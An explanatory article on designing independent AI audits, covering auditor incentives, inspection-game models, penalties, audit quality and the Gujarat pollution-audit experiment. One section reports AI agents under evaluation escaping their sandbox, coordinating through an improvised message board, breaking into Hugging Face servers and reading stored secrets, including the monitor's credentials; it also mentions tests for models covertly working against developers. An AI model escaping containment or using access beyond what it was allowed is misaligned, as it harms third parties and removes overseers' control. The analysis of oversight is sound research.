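# Designing independent audits of AI systems: how incentives shape what auditors, informants and judges report

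## What an AI audit is and who produces its findings

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, in which a qualified examiner compares the evidence with the company's claims or with a standard. Older industries have long had similar checks. Accountants go through company books, laboratories test children's toys, and inspectors visit nursing homes, and the public relies on them to examine what it cannot see for itself. AI auditing is much newer. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit, even as the head of the AI company Anthropic was proposing that outside evaluators check whether the industry had really slowed down.

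An audit's findings come from people and from programs that people build and tune. Most of these people stand to gain or lose from what the audit finds. An engineer who reports a fault may annoy the manager who decides on her promotion, and an evaluation firm that finds nothing may get its next contract more easily. So the accuracy of an audit, measured separately for missed faults and false accusations, depends both on technical skill and on how the designer of the audit regime chooses, pays, checks and protects those who raise suspicions and those who rule on them.

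### What auditors examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the audit of a leading developer into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require access to information that the company does not publish. The paper grades audits by "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor still relies on the company's word.

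An auditor may examine the model itself, which is the trained program that turns a request into an answer or an action, or the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that track what the model does. She may also examine the company's practices, such as how it protects its models from theft or who decides that a model is ready for release. The agreements that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed with four outside evaluators in November 2026 cover much of this range. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the existing safeguards would detect this. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during the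 company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and researchers from Goodfire will analyse models partway through training. Some of these people will be embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer's premises or systems for a period.

Developers also test their own models, and their staff know the system and can see all of it, but Brundage and colleagues find self-testing insufficient. People who work closely together come to share blind spots. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough also profits from releasing it, which pressures its safety team to narrow the tests or sign off early. In tests before release, outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that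 developers then fixed.

"Outside" can mean several things, though. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outsider Oversight* that, by convention, a company that examines its own products carries out a first-party audit. A customer, or someone the customer hires, carries out a second-party audit. An "ostensibly" independent body engaged for the purpose carries out a third-party audit. The qualifier matters because some people would call a consultant a third party even when the developer picks her, pays her and controls what she publishes. Raji and colleagues cite the consulting firm ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, where HireVue's involvement in publication led to conflicting accounts of the result.

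In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen described how her team sorted many assessment efforts by how independent the assessor was and how narrow the question was. Assessors with no tie to the company can speak without fear of retaliation, but they often cannot get the technical details or even check that the company's data are accurate. The independent audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools are narrow, because they test for a specific measure of bias. This makes the tools easy to compare, but it is of little use for discovering a form of discrimination that nobody has thought to measure.

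### One finding, from suspicion to lawsuit

A suspicion signal is any report, score or alert that indicates something may be wrong, whoever or whatever produces it. Adjudication is the decision about whether to uphold the suspicion and what to do as a result. A suspicion can be adjudicated several times, as one was at OpenAI in 2026.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were exploiting a flaw to get out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and onto the open internet. On 27 June, an automated monitor raised another alert, caused by a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) moving around the network with the help of an improvised message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. This account comes from OpenAI's own technical report, as summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could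 have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI conceded in the report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert in June.

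OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* and promised a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. By 29 July it was also working with METR and Redwood Research on a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July.

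Fifteen states then told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and California's served one in October. California sued on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court had yet ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

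Nearly six months passed between the first suspicion and the lawsuit. The easiest chance to prevent the damage probably came on 27 June, and it was up to on-call employees of the company whose systems were under suspicion to take it.

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 179 of these as significant risks. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. They also tracked what policymakers did with 211 adverse findings, and found some documented uptake for 40 and binding action in one case. Their test for company responses counts a developer that quietly repairs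 a fault the same as one that ignores it, so the 86% is better evidence that outsiders can rarely confirm a repair than that developers rarely make one.

### What the participants stand to gain or lose

Staff usually see problems first and have the most to lose by reporting them. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Even in a company that punishes nobody, the incentives work against acting on a problem. An engineer who halts a test has to answer for the delay the same day, but if she was right, she gets no credit because the disaster she prevented never happens.

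An automated monitor's findings still depend on people's incentives, because people with careers to protect set its alert threshold. A low threshold overwhelms the on-call team with false alarms, while a high one saves everyone trouble until something goes badly wrong.

Outside researchers don't work for the developer, so they don't risk offending an employer there, and a striking result builds their reputation. *Gender Shades*, an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, pushed the US government's standards laboratory to measure demographic differences in its regular tests of facial recognition. For years, the laboratory had overlooked that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. But the desire for a striking result can tempt researchers to overstate a weak one, and their independence also leaves them with poor access to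 the systems they audit.

Professional evaluators are funded by fees or donations. An evaluator that charges the developer depends on the developer hiring it again. One funded by donations still needs the developer to give it access, and it must also satisfy its donors, some of whom may be more willing to fund alarming results than dull ones.

Company committees can act fastest because they can hold up a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, reports that a trial revealed two occasions when OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for models to be delayed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, said it had met no pushback. The group welcomed this but complained that it knew too little about when and why the committee had acted. Committee members risk being wrong about an expensive delay, and they depend on the company for much of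 their information.

Regulators and prosecutors benefit from a visible success and suffer when a case collapses or a disaster they failed to foresee occurs. Their actions also affect what developers will tell them next time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and that count came from OpenAI's own reports to his office. A developer that sees this may conclude that keeping careful records helps the other side write its complaint. Judges should have the least at stake in the outcome, but they depend on the evidence that the parties bring them, and it reaches them late.

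### Rules under which honesty pays

The designer of an audit regime cannot see what these participants know. She doesn't know whether a system has a fault (otherwise she would not need an audit), and she cannot see whether the auditor ran the hard tests or only the easy ones. Telling participants to be honest will do little. But she can set the rules: who appoints the auditor, what the fee depends on, who checks the work, and what happens to someone whose report proves wrong.

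Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. For example, when two children share a cake, a parent can have one cut and the other choose. The child who cuts expects to be left with the smaller piece, so he cuts as evenly as he can. The parent doesn't need to measure anything or trust either child.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can be bad. For example, developers might hire only lenient auditors, and auditors, knowing this, might be lenient. An auditor that became strict on its own would lose its clients, and a developer that was alone in hiring a strict auditor would face embarrassing findings that its rivals avoid. This arrangement can last for years without anyone conspiring to maintain it. Rules are incentive-compatible when they make honest work and honest reporting each participant's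 best choice, so that honesty becomes the equilibrium.

Here, a participant is independent if its income, access and prospects do not depend on which finding it reports. A participant can lack this independence even when a contract provides for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its third-party assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. On paper, this makes assessors independent as far as the fee is concerned, but the same document shows that they must submit their publications to OpenAI for written approval, which the company explains as a check on confidentiality and accuracy.

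In a hypothetical case, an auditor has a $100,000 contract that comes up for renewal every year. The chance of renewal is 90% after a clean report and 50% after an adverse one. Reporting a fault therefore costs the auditor 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000 in expected income, although the contract has no clause about the result. An auditor that declines the fee avoids this loss but can still lose its access.

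A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that OpenAI could redact METR and Redwood's report and decline to invite the same people next time, so their future access depended on the company's goodwill. The commenter was pointing to an incentive, and praised the investigators' work without accusing them of softening anything. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to look at more data. Still, someone who reads only the finished report has no good way to tell whether the investigators held back, and has to judge partly by what they would have gained from doing so.

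### What a single flag is worth

Suppose that 10% of AI systems have a serious fault, and that a careful auditor flags 80% of the faulty systems and 5% of the sound ones. (The figures are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are faulty and the auditor flags 80 of them. The other 900 are sound and she flags 45 of those by mistake. That makes 125 flags, of which 80 are right:

P(fault | flag) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

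A system with a single flag thus has a 64% chance of being faulty. More than a third of flags are false, even though the auditor wrongly flags only one sound system in twenty, because sound systems are nine times as common as faulty ones. A flag therefore needs adjudication before anyone acts on it as proven. A clean report is more reliable. Of the 875 systems that get one, 20 are faulty, so the chance of a hidden fault falls from 10% to about 2.3%.

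All of this holds only if the auditor works carefully and reports what she finds. If she does the work but suppresses half of her flags, chosen at random, to keep her clients happy, each flag she publishes still has a 64% chance of being right. But 60 of the roughly 938 systems with clean reports are then faulty, so the chance of a fault behind a clean report is 6.4%, almost three times what a trusting reader would assume. If she does no work and flags 125 systems at random, about 12 or 13 of them will be faulty, so a flag means a 10% chance of a fault, the same as before the audit. The idle auditor and the careful one each give the designer 125 flags, so she can't tell which auditor she has by counting them.

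## Modelling the audit as a game between auditor and developer

An auditor's effort depends on what she expects to find. What she finds depends on how carefully the developer worked, which depends on whether the developer expected her to look. Game theorists call this an inspection game. They have applied it to arms control, tax collection, fare evasion and pollution, and it also suits AI audits, with some adjustments.

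### The inspection game

A developer has promised certain safety work and must decide whether to do it or cut corners. Cutting corners saves the developer 2 (in millions of dollars, say) but costs it 10 if the auditor catches it. The auditor decides whether to inspect. An inspection costs her 1, and catching the developer earns her 5 in fees and reputation. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. We assume for now that an inspection always reveals whether the developer cut corners.

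| | Auditor inspects | Auditor stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does the work | Developer 0, auditor −1 | Developer 0, auditor 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | Developer −8, auditor +4 | Developer +2, auditor 0 |

None of the four cells is stable. If the developer always does the work, the auditor saves money by not inspecting. The developer then gains by cutting corners, which makes inspecting worthwhile, and once the auditor inspects, the developer does better to do the work again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each side randomises between its two options with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its own.

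Let q be the chance of an inspection. A developer that cuts corners gains 2 for certain and loses 10 with probability q, so it is indifferent when

2 − 10q = 0, which gives q = 20%.

Let v be the chance that the developer cuts corners. An inspection costs the auditor 1 and earns her 5 with probability v, so she is indifferent when

5v − 1 = 0, which gives v = 20%.

This can happen without anyone choosing at random. In a market of 100 such developers, 20 cut corners, and the auditor visits 20 developers without knowing which ones cut corners. On average she catches 4 of them and misses the other 16.

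The developer's payoffs (the 2 and the 10) determine how often the auditor inspects, and the auditor's payoffs (the 1 and the 5) determine how often the developer cuts corners. Most of the odd results in this field arise because each side's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs in this way.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies a simultaneous game of this kind to machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example after someone asks a company to delete their records. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and the auditor chooses how intensively to check. A company that fails the check pays a fine and must then remove the data properly, which costs its model some performance. The paper assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant characteristics of the AI system and the share of data to remove, from sources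 such as the model registries under the EU's AI Act. An auditor of a leading developer's safety work rarely knows as much and, in particular, may have little idea how much the developer saves by skipping a test.

### Why a higher penalty may change nothing

If the penalty doubles to 20, the developer's condition becomes 2 − 20q = 0, so the inspection rate falls to 10%. The auditor's condition doesn't contain the penalty, so 20% of developers still cut corners. Out of 100 developers, the auditor now catches only 2 of the 20 who cut corners and misses the other 18.

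Just after the increase, developers still face a 20% chance of inspection. Cutting corners would cost them 4 on average and save only 2, so they stop. The auditor's inspections then find nothing, so she inspects less often. As inspections become rarer, some developers start cutting corners again. This continues until one in five is doing so, as before, because an inspection isn't worth its cost until then.

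Tsebelis (1990) derived this result for criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, and it is now known as the paradox of penalties. He proposed changing the payoffs of the police. In the example above, halving the cost of an inspection to 0.5 or doubling the reward for a catch to 10 would reduce corner-cutting to 10%. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of mixed equilibrium in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, for two AI models trained as problem-solver and auditor. They note that stronger penalties can deter the solver from misbehaving but also reduce the auditor's incentive to check.

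In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) questions whether the paradox describes real offenders. He split the payoffs into their components, rebuilt the game using empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. This could happen if, for example, the auditor's payoff also depends on the fine. An auditor who keeps half of every fine earns 5 from a fine of 10 and 10 from a fine of 20, so doubling the fine would halve corner-cutting. The paradox is therefore better treated as a reason to examine the auditor's incentives than as a prediction that fines will fail.

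It also applies only where the penalty is already larger than the saving. If the penalty is less than 2, the developer will cut corners even when the auditor inspects every time, and a higher penalty is needed to deter it. This may be the more common situation in AI, since Casper and colleagues documented binding action by policymakers after only one of 211 adverse findings.

### Committing to an inspection rate

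The paradox disappears if the auditor can fix her inspection rate in advance and developers believe her. Suppose a contract binds her to inspect 21% of developers, chosen at random. Cutting corners now brings a developer 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 on average, so every developer does the work. One extra inspection per 100 developers reduces the number who cut corners from 20 to zero. Raising the penalty also becomes useful again. With a penalty of 20, an inspection rate of 11% is enough to deter every developer, which saves the auditor ten visits per 100 developers.

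Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in their survey *Inspection games* (2002), because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Recursive inspection games* extends the idea to an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. When she commits to the randomised schedule she would have used anyway, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A developer that knows the auditor has made her last visit of the year can break the rules until January without fear of inspection, so the auditor's contract should always leave her at least one visit in reserve.

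The promise is hard to keep because, if it works, the auditor catches no one. She makes 21 inspections at a cost of 21 and earns no rewards. With the payoffs above, she would not want to make the promise. If she could choose the rate herself, she would do better to commit to 19%. Every developer would then cut corners, since 2 − 1.9 is still a gain, and she would earn 4 on each of 19 inspections. So a regulator, or someone else who cares about the harm from corner-cutting, should set the rate, and the auditor should be paid for inspecting whether or not she catches anyone.

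An inspector's reputation can sometimes replace a contract. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, showed that a forward-looking inspector who faces a population of short-lived and imperfectly rational offenders does as well as one who can commit to an inspection rate. She keeps inspecting because it affects how the next offenders behave. But the leading AI developers are few and will deal with the same auditors for years. Because they can test whether an auditor keeps up her rate, and may have a say in whether she stays, a binding rule looks safer here than relying on her reputation.

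Developers must also know how likely an audit is. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), when the auditor commits to an audit policy that agents can observe, it deters an agent from gaming a decision system if the chance of an audit times the penalty is at least as large as the gain from gaming. When the policy is hidden, agents respond to their own estimate of the chance, which may be lower than the truth. Inspections that nobody expects can still catch a developer, but they do little to deter it.

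An auditor can publish how often it audits without publishing the dates. A developer that knows the auditor comes on the first Monday of each quarter needs to behave well only on those four days a year. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates a company that adjusts its reports based on the time, the audit information it has seen and the results so far. The auditor can commit to fixed dates, random draws or a rule that increases scrutiny after suspicious results. The benchmark tests particular evasion tactics and doesn't calculate anyone's best strategy. Its simulated auditor also always learns the true figure, which few auditors of AI systems can count on.

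An auditor may also gain from not committing all her visits in advance. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, studied enforcement that can remedy harm as well as deter it. An enforcer may then prefer to wait and match the response to the amount of non-compliance. An auditor who had allotted all her visits by lottery could not have sent anyone to OpenAI after the alert of 27 June 2026, when its agents were already moving around the network. A regime could commit to a minimum rate of random inspections and reserve some visits for following up suspicion signals.

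### Finding a fault and reporting it

So far, every fault that the auditor found became public. In practice she makes a second decision after the inspection, which is whether to report what she found. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, built this into her definition of audit quality in 1981. She defined it as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In other words,

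audit quality = P(finds the fault) × P(reports it once found).

The careful auditor from the running example finds 80% of faults and reports all of them, so her quality is 0.8. If she hides half of what she finds, her quality falls to 0.4, even though she tests as well as before.

An auditor who wants to please a client is likely to hide flags selectively, suppressing those that identify real faults, which are expensive for the client, and publishing the mistaken ones, which the client can easily refute. The table compares four auditors who each examine 1,000 systems, 100 of them faulty.

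| Auditor | Faults reported | Sound systems flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Chance of a fault behind a clean report | Outcomes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80%, reports all | 80 | 45 | 64% | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Finds 80%, hides half of the real faults | 40 | 45 | 47% | 6.6% | 89.5% |
| Finds 40%, reports all | 40 | 45 | 47% | 6.6% | 89.5% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | no flags | 10% | 90% |

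An auditor who hides half the faults reports the same figures as one who misses half, so nobody can tell them apart by reading their reports. Someone has to check the auditor's working papers or examine the same systems again to learn whether the auditor needs better tests or a stronger incentive to report faults.

The last column shows why audit accuracy needs separate counts for missed faults and false accusations. The auditor who never flags anything is right about 90% of systems, slightly more often than the one who hides half the faults, because most systems are sound. DeAngelo's definition ignores false accusations, so an auditor who flagged every system would score a perfect 1.

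Financial auditing has an ongoing dispute of this sort. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) found in *The State of Audit Quality* that auditors' opinions on company accounts are extraordinarily accurate. Material misstatements seem to have become less common, and the market value lost when companies disclose serious corrections is about 0.025% of the market's average annual value. But inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, a rate that its chair called "unacceptably high". Both findings can be true, because when most accounts are sound, a careless auditor who approves them will usually be right. Corrections also include only the errors that someone found and disclosed, so a low number of them is weaker evidence that concealment is rare than that honest mistakes are rare.

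Concealment also weakens deterrence. Suppose that an inspection detects corner-cutting as reliably as the careful auditor detects faults, and that every published flag costs the developer 10. A developer that cuts corners then faces an 80% chance of a flag if inspected, but one that does the work still faces a 5% chance. Cutting corners therefore adds only 75 percentage points to the risk, and the auditor must commit to an inspection rate above

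2 / (10 × 0.75) = 27%.

If the auditor hides half of the real faults, the difference shrinks to 35 points and the inspection rate needed to deter corner-cutting rises to 57%. If she hides three quarters of them, the difference shrinks to 15 points. An inspection then lowers the corner-cutter's expected payoff by only 1.5 more than its honest rival's, and even inspecting every developer would not deter it.

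The pressure on an auditor can do damage even if she hides nothing. In the simpler game, inspections are always correct and the auditor has made no commitment. If reporting a fault costs her 3 in future business, catching one is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her, so inspecting is worthwhile only if at least half of developers cut corners. Corner-cutting therefore rises from 20% to 50%. She still inspects 20% of the time and reports every fault she finds, so a reviewer who checked only how often she inspects and how honestly she reports would see no change. If a report costs her 6, she loses by making one, so she has no reason to inspect and every developer cuts corners. A bribe works in the same way, by making silence worth more than a report.

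### Auditing many developers at once

A regulator usually has to divide a limited number of audits among many companies, each of which knows more about itself than the regulator does. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how to do this for agents who report which category they belong to, such as benefit applicants who state their savings. A more favourable category brings a larger payment. The designer announces how likely she is to audit each category, and anyone she catches in a false claim pays a penalty. If these audit probabilities allow several equilibria, Das, Yu and Zhang assume that the agents settle on the worst one for the designer.

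One of their examples translates easily to AI. Suppose that half of the developers have weak safeguards and half have strong ones. A release is worth 1 to a developer that admits to weak safeguards and 2 to one that claims strong ones, and a false claim costs 4 if an audit exposes it. If claims of strong safeguards are audited with probability p, a developer with weak safeguards gets 1 from telling the truth and expects 2 − 4p from lying. Below p = 25% all the weak developers lie, and above it they all tell the truth. At exactly 25% they are indifferent, so a cautious designer has to assume that they lie and should set p slightly higher.

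Das and colleagues also found that:

- **Higher penalties help.** When the penalty rises, the designer can reduce the audit rate in proportion. The agents face the same expected loss and behave as before, and she pays for fewer audits. This is the opposite of Tsebelis's result, and the difference comes from her commitment.
- **Complete honesty can cost too much.** If audits are expensive and nearly everyone belongs to the top category anyway, it is cheaper to let the few others claim it as well.
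- **Adapting to the reports need not help.** The designer might wait to see how many agents claim each category before she sets her rates. This gives her no advantage when she pays for each audit, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments from one category to the next. Agents care only about the rates that they end up facing, and she could have announced those at the start.

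Suppose there are 100 developers in the example and the regulator has a fixed budget. If she can afford 25 audits or fewer, there is an equilibrium in which everyone claims strong safeguards, because the audits are spread too thinly to deter a developer from lying when the others lie too. If she can afford a few more than 25, she can break this equilibrium by threatening to audit the top category heavily whenever too many developers claim it. Once everyone is honest, only 50 developers make the claim and she carries out about 13 audits. If a finance ministry then cut the budget because half of it was unspent, the lying would return.

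These results assume so many agents that no single one affects the overall pattern of reports. There are only a few leading AI developers, and one of them changing its claim would change the pattern noticeably. The model also assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim, but in the standing example a careful auditor misses one fault in five. Das and colleagues list both a finite number of agents and noisy verification as open problems. They also assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment for the false claim, which may be hard to arrange when a release is worth billions. Finally, they assume that each agent knows its own category, but a developer may sincerely believe that its safeguards are strong when they are weak.

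The paper relaxes one demanding assumption, that the designer knows how common each category is. It gives a learning method whose average loss, compared with the best fixed rates in hindsight, shrinks towards zero over many rounds. A benefits office has thousands of claims to learn from, but the supervisor of a few developers with a few major releases a year would learn slowly.

### Rules that a better-informed developer cannot evade

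Some rules cannot work no matter how often the auditor inspects. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked which rules a regulator can enforce if the provider knows how its system behaves but the regulator sees only the system's outputs on a limited number of tests. The regulator wants every compliant provider to enter the market and every non-compliant one to stay out.

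Her tool combines an entry fee with a licence that lets the provider earn more or less, up to a cap, depending on its test results. No licence on offer should let a non-compliant provider expect to earn back its fee, and at least one should be worth more than the fee to a compliant provider. In the standing example, suppose a licence is worth $10 million after a clean report and nothing after a flag. A faulty system gets a clean report 20% of the time, so its provider expects $2 million. A sound system gets one 95% of the time, so its provider expects $9.5 million. A fee of $5 million keeps the faulty system out and lets the sound one in, without the regulator needing to know which is which. But if the auditor hides half of the real faults, the faulty system gets a clean report 60% of the time, so its provider expects $6 million and enters.

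Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme exists only if the set of forbidden test behaviours is closed and convex. Closed means the set includes its boundary. Convex means, roughly, that a random mixture of two forbidden systems is also forbidden. If some mixture isn't forbidden, a provider can combine two forbidden systems into a service that passes.

Suppose a rule requires more than 65% accuracy for women and more than 65% for men. One model scores 90% for women and 50% for men, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that tosses a coin to decide which model answers each request achieves 70% for both groups and passes. If the regulator bans this, she must also ban an honest provider whose single model scores 70% for both, because the outputs look the same. Both groups do get 70% accuracy, but the provider has improved neither model, so whether the coin toss counts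 as cheating depends on what the rule is for.

Checklists usually have this weakness, even when each item would be enforceable alone. The regulator can switch to an average, which is always enforceable, but then both lopsided models pass with 70%. Or she can forbid everything that a mixture of bad models could imitate, but then she excludes some good providers. The theorem doesn't establish whether passing the lopsided models or excluding good providers is the worse mistake.

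One experiment used models that classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often relied on the background. The experiment treated this model as non-compliant and compared it with one trained to do well on the hardest group of pictures. After 300 samples for calibration, the better model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's never recovered the fee of 15. However, the regulator knew in advance which fault to look for, which an auditor of a new AI system often doesn't, because she had built her set of forbidden behaviours from that same ordinary model mixed with random guessing.

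The scheme also relies on developers knowing their own systems and staying out when they expect to lose money. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert in June and still judged that the evaluation could continue, so a developer's private knowledge may be less useful than the model assumes. A developer that fears falling behind its rivals might also enter at a loss, which the model excludes by treating each developer separately. The regulator must have the power to tie a developer's earnings to its test results, and her tests must expose the fault. A fault that appears once in 10,000 requests has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 random tests.

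Neither Das and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues model an auditor with her own interests. In both models, the designer sees the test results directly instead of relying on a report from someone who could gain by hiding a fault.

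## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Economists had studied this conflict mainly in theory until four of them ran an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed the arrangement for about half of the audited plants in two industrial regions and left it unchanged for the rest.

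### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied environmental audits in Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant in three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

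The court had also adopted several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for a false report. Still, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the results unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while sampling a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

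The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use her.
2. A central fund paid her a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Duflo and her colleagues called these second measurements back-checks.
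4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks put 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An invented figure that narrowly passes attracts less attention than one that looks too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

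The new rules reduced false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating remained. 39% of the particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They too reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

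About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they gave reasons to think those readings were genuine.

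Honest audits thus changed behaviour mainly where an honest report would have expensive consequences. AI developers currently have less to fear from an honest report, since Casper and colleagues found that adverse findings rarely lead to binding action.

Every plant under the new rules was subject to random assignment, the central fund, back-checks and accuracy pay, so the experiment can't separate their effects. There is weaker evidence about accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution at these plants fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. But neither comparison was randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the results.

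The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks deter little because a reputation for leniency still wins clients. An assigned auditor can't afford to do the sampling if the fee doesn't cover it. Anyone who copied only one part for AI audits would have little evidence that it works alone.

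Some of the conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce for AI. A second laboratory can sample the same outlet ten days later with the same equipment, but two competent evaluators may disagree about how to test whether a model hides its intentions. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, many more than could audit a leading AI developer today. Even in Gujarat, around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the legal penalty could be closure, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to stay away. A voluntary regime for AI would probably miss more of the developers that most need auditing.

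### Auditor shopping

Auditor shopping means choosing the most favourable auditor or finished report. Choosing among auditors encourages them to be lenient, and choosing among finished reports can mislead the public even if every auditor is careful and honest.

In the running example, a careful auditor misses one faulty system in five. If the developer of a faulty system hires two such auditors and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gives it a clean report is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. With three auditors, the chance is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. If the developer gets a clean report, it publishes that one and withholds the rest.

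| Auditors whom every developer may try | Chance that a faulty system gets a clean report | Chance of a fault behind a published clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 49% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.0% |

With ten auditors, a clean report barely lowers the probability that a system is faulty from the initial 10%. This happens even though nobody has lied and each auditor could defend her work in court.

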